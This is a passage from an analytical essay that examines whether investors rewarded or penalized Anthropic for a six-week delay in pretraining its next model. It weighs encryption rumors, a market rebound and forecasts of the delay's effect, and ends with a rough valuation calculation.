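| Midday | | About $101 | +9.9% | 62% |
| 1:27 p.m. | | $102.32 | +11.4% | 72% |
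| 4:00 p.m. | Trading ends | $106.45 | +15.9% | 100% |
| By 8:29 p.m. | Anthropic's encryption papers are public | Market closed | – | – |

Less than half of the rise came in the first hour or so, when the delay was the most recent news about Anthropic. Nolan's article, published at 10:33, mentions the rumors but not Reuters' report, which probably came out afterward. The price of a heavily traded share usually reflects a simple public announcement within minutes, so the delay probably doesn't explain a gain of more than $4 in the last two and a half hours of the day.

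The early gain of 5% to 7% is therefore the part most likely to be connected to the delay. It is about the size of a typical daily swing. It also doesn't isolate the delay's effect, because the market had been closed since Friday and the opening price was the first to reflect the weekend's rumors.

### Rival explanations

Journalists attributed the rise in Anthropic's shares to different news. The Spanish news agency Europa Press linked it to the delay in the headline of *EEUU.- Anthropic sube un 12% en Bolsa* (2026). Tangermann's *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It's Discovered Something Earth-Shaking* (2026) attributed it mainly to the encryption rumors and did not mention the delay.

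Elon Musk had helped spread those rumors. Tangermann's *Anthropic Preparing Announcement About Its Encryption Discovery* (2026) describes a post in which Musk said he had heard that an AI lab could break RSA-2048, a standard that protects much of the internet. Anthropic's announcement was actually about post-quantum encryption, which is designed to resist future quantum computers. Reuters' *Anthropic plans announcement around 'the security of post-quantum encryption', sources say* (2026) could not establish how serious the problem was, and investors who bought on Monday afternoon were still guessing.

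Cybersecurity shares rose, with Cloudflare up 11.9% and CrowdStrike up 8.3%, which suggests that investors took the story seriously. A threat to encryption gave them a reason to buy shares in either company, but the delay gave them no obvious reason to do so.

Anthropic's papers had little practical effect. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that they only slightly weaken the mathematics behind two encryption standards. The discovery could still have made Anthropic more attractive to investors, because one of its unreleased Claude models had found the results. If that moved the price, investors were paying for the capabilities of Anthropic's models, and their purchases don't show whether they value restraint.

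A rebound in AI shares had also begun before the essay came out. Salina Post's *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026) describes the previous week as the US market's best since April 2025, after severe swings earlier in November. Anthropic had fallen below its $83 offering price during that turmoil and gained 10.98% on Friday without any known news about a delay. 정 thinks bargain hunters contributed to Monday's rise, although the same article reports a view that the safety measures had increased trust in the company.

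Trading was heavy on Monday. Investors exchanged 335.5 million Anthropic shares, 2.3 times as many as on Friday. That comparison exaggerates the increase because Friday was the day after Thanksgiving, when US markets close three hours early.

Investors may also have been reacting to a story about revenue. 24/7 Wall St. summarizes a market podcast that mentioned a leaked memo putting annualized revenue near $1 trillion. That is about 15 times the third-quarter rate and hard to believe as a description of current sales, but even a rumor of much faster growth could raise the share price.

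Semblen's *Anthropic delays training of next AI model* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay the same day proposing shared safety standards and limits on how far AI can surpass people. If investors concluded that Anthropic's main rival might slow down too, they had less reason to worry that Anthropic would lose customers because of the delay. Amodei's proposed legislation would also give them less reason to worry, because it would bind the whole industry. Investors may therefore have been reacting to the prospect of coordinated restraint, which is much less risky for a company than holding back alone.

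### Into December

The shares kept rising after Monday, to $111.78 at Wednesday's close and $119.68 early on Thursday afternoon, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). They were then 30% above their price before the essay. By that point, investors had had time to correct the price if they had misjudged the delay on Monday.

This makes a delayed penalty less likely, but it doesn't strengthen the case for a reward. Encryption was still in the news. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), published on Wednesday, eight technology companies urged organizations to move to the new standards faster. On Thursday Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks were each up about 17%. Some investors may also have been buying before December 11, when Nasdaq will announce changes to its Nasdaq-100 index.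 Funds that track the index would have to buy Anthropic's shares if the company were added.

Investors did not visibly penalize Anthropic for the delay, but there is no proof that they rewarded it. The delay's effect on the share price could have been positive, zero or modestly negative. If the encryption news and the rebound together added 16%, for example, and the delay took away 2%, the shares would still have gained about 14%.

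### A small delay and a large one

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, expects the delay to have a much smaller effect on the technology itself. In the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*), though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small partly because Anthropic can keep improving its methods through its other research during the delay.

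The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it up the whole time AI was taking over AI research. In the same model, this would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. But Anthropic has promised the wait only as an experiment.

A rough calculation shows how little the pretraining delay should matter to shareholders. Suppose that all of Anthropic's future profits arrive six weeks late, and that investors discount future profits by 10% a year:

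loss of value = 1 − 1 ÷ 1.10^(6/52) = 1.1%

That is about $13 billion for a company worth $1.23 trillion. If profits were delayed by only two or three days, in line with the estimate for capabilities, the loss would be less than $1 billion. Either amount would be too small to notice among the daily movements of a stock that typically swings by at least 6.5%.

The delay could even bring small financial benefits. Anthropic could use some of the idle computing power to serve paying customers, and better protection for its weights would make it harder for a thief to copy its most valuable product. A shareholder who cared only about profit might therefore accept a six-week delay.

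By the same formula, a year's delay would reduce the company's value by 9%, or more than $110 billion, before counting any customers permanently lost to better models. Investors' reaction to a six-week delay can't simply be scaled up to predict their reaction to a year's delay. They can treat six weeks as an ordinary change to a training schedule, but after a year the company might have lost its lead.

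The reason for a delay also matters. When Google postponed Gemini 3.5 Pro, investors learned that the model wasn't good enough yet, and Alphabet's shares fell. Anthropic postponed a model that it had not started to train, so investors learned nothing bad about the model's quality. Anthropic's investors might respond more like Alphabet's if the company finished a model that customers wanted and then refused to sell it.

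Anthropic's decision in January on whether to extend the delay could provide a better test. An extension would cost more than the first six weeks, and analysts could compare the reaction with about 30 daily returns instead of five. The announcement would still need to fall on a day without other major news about the company.
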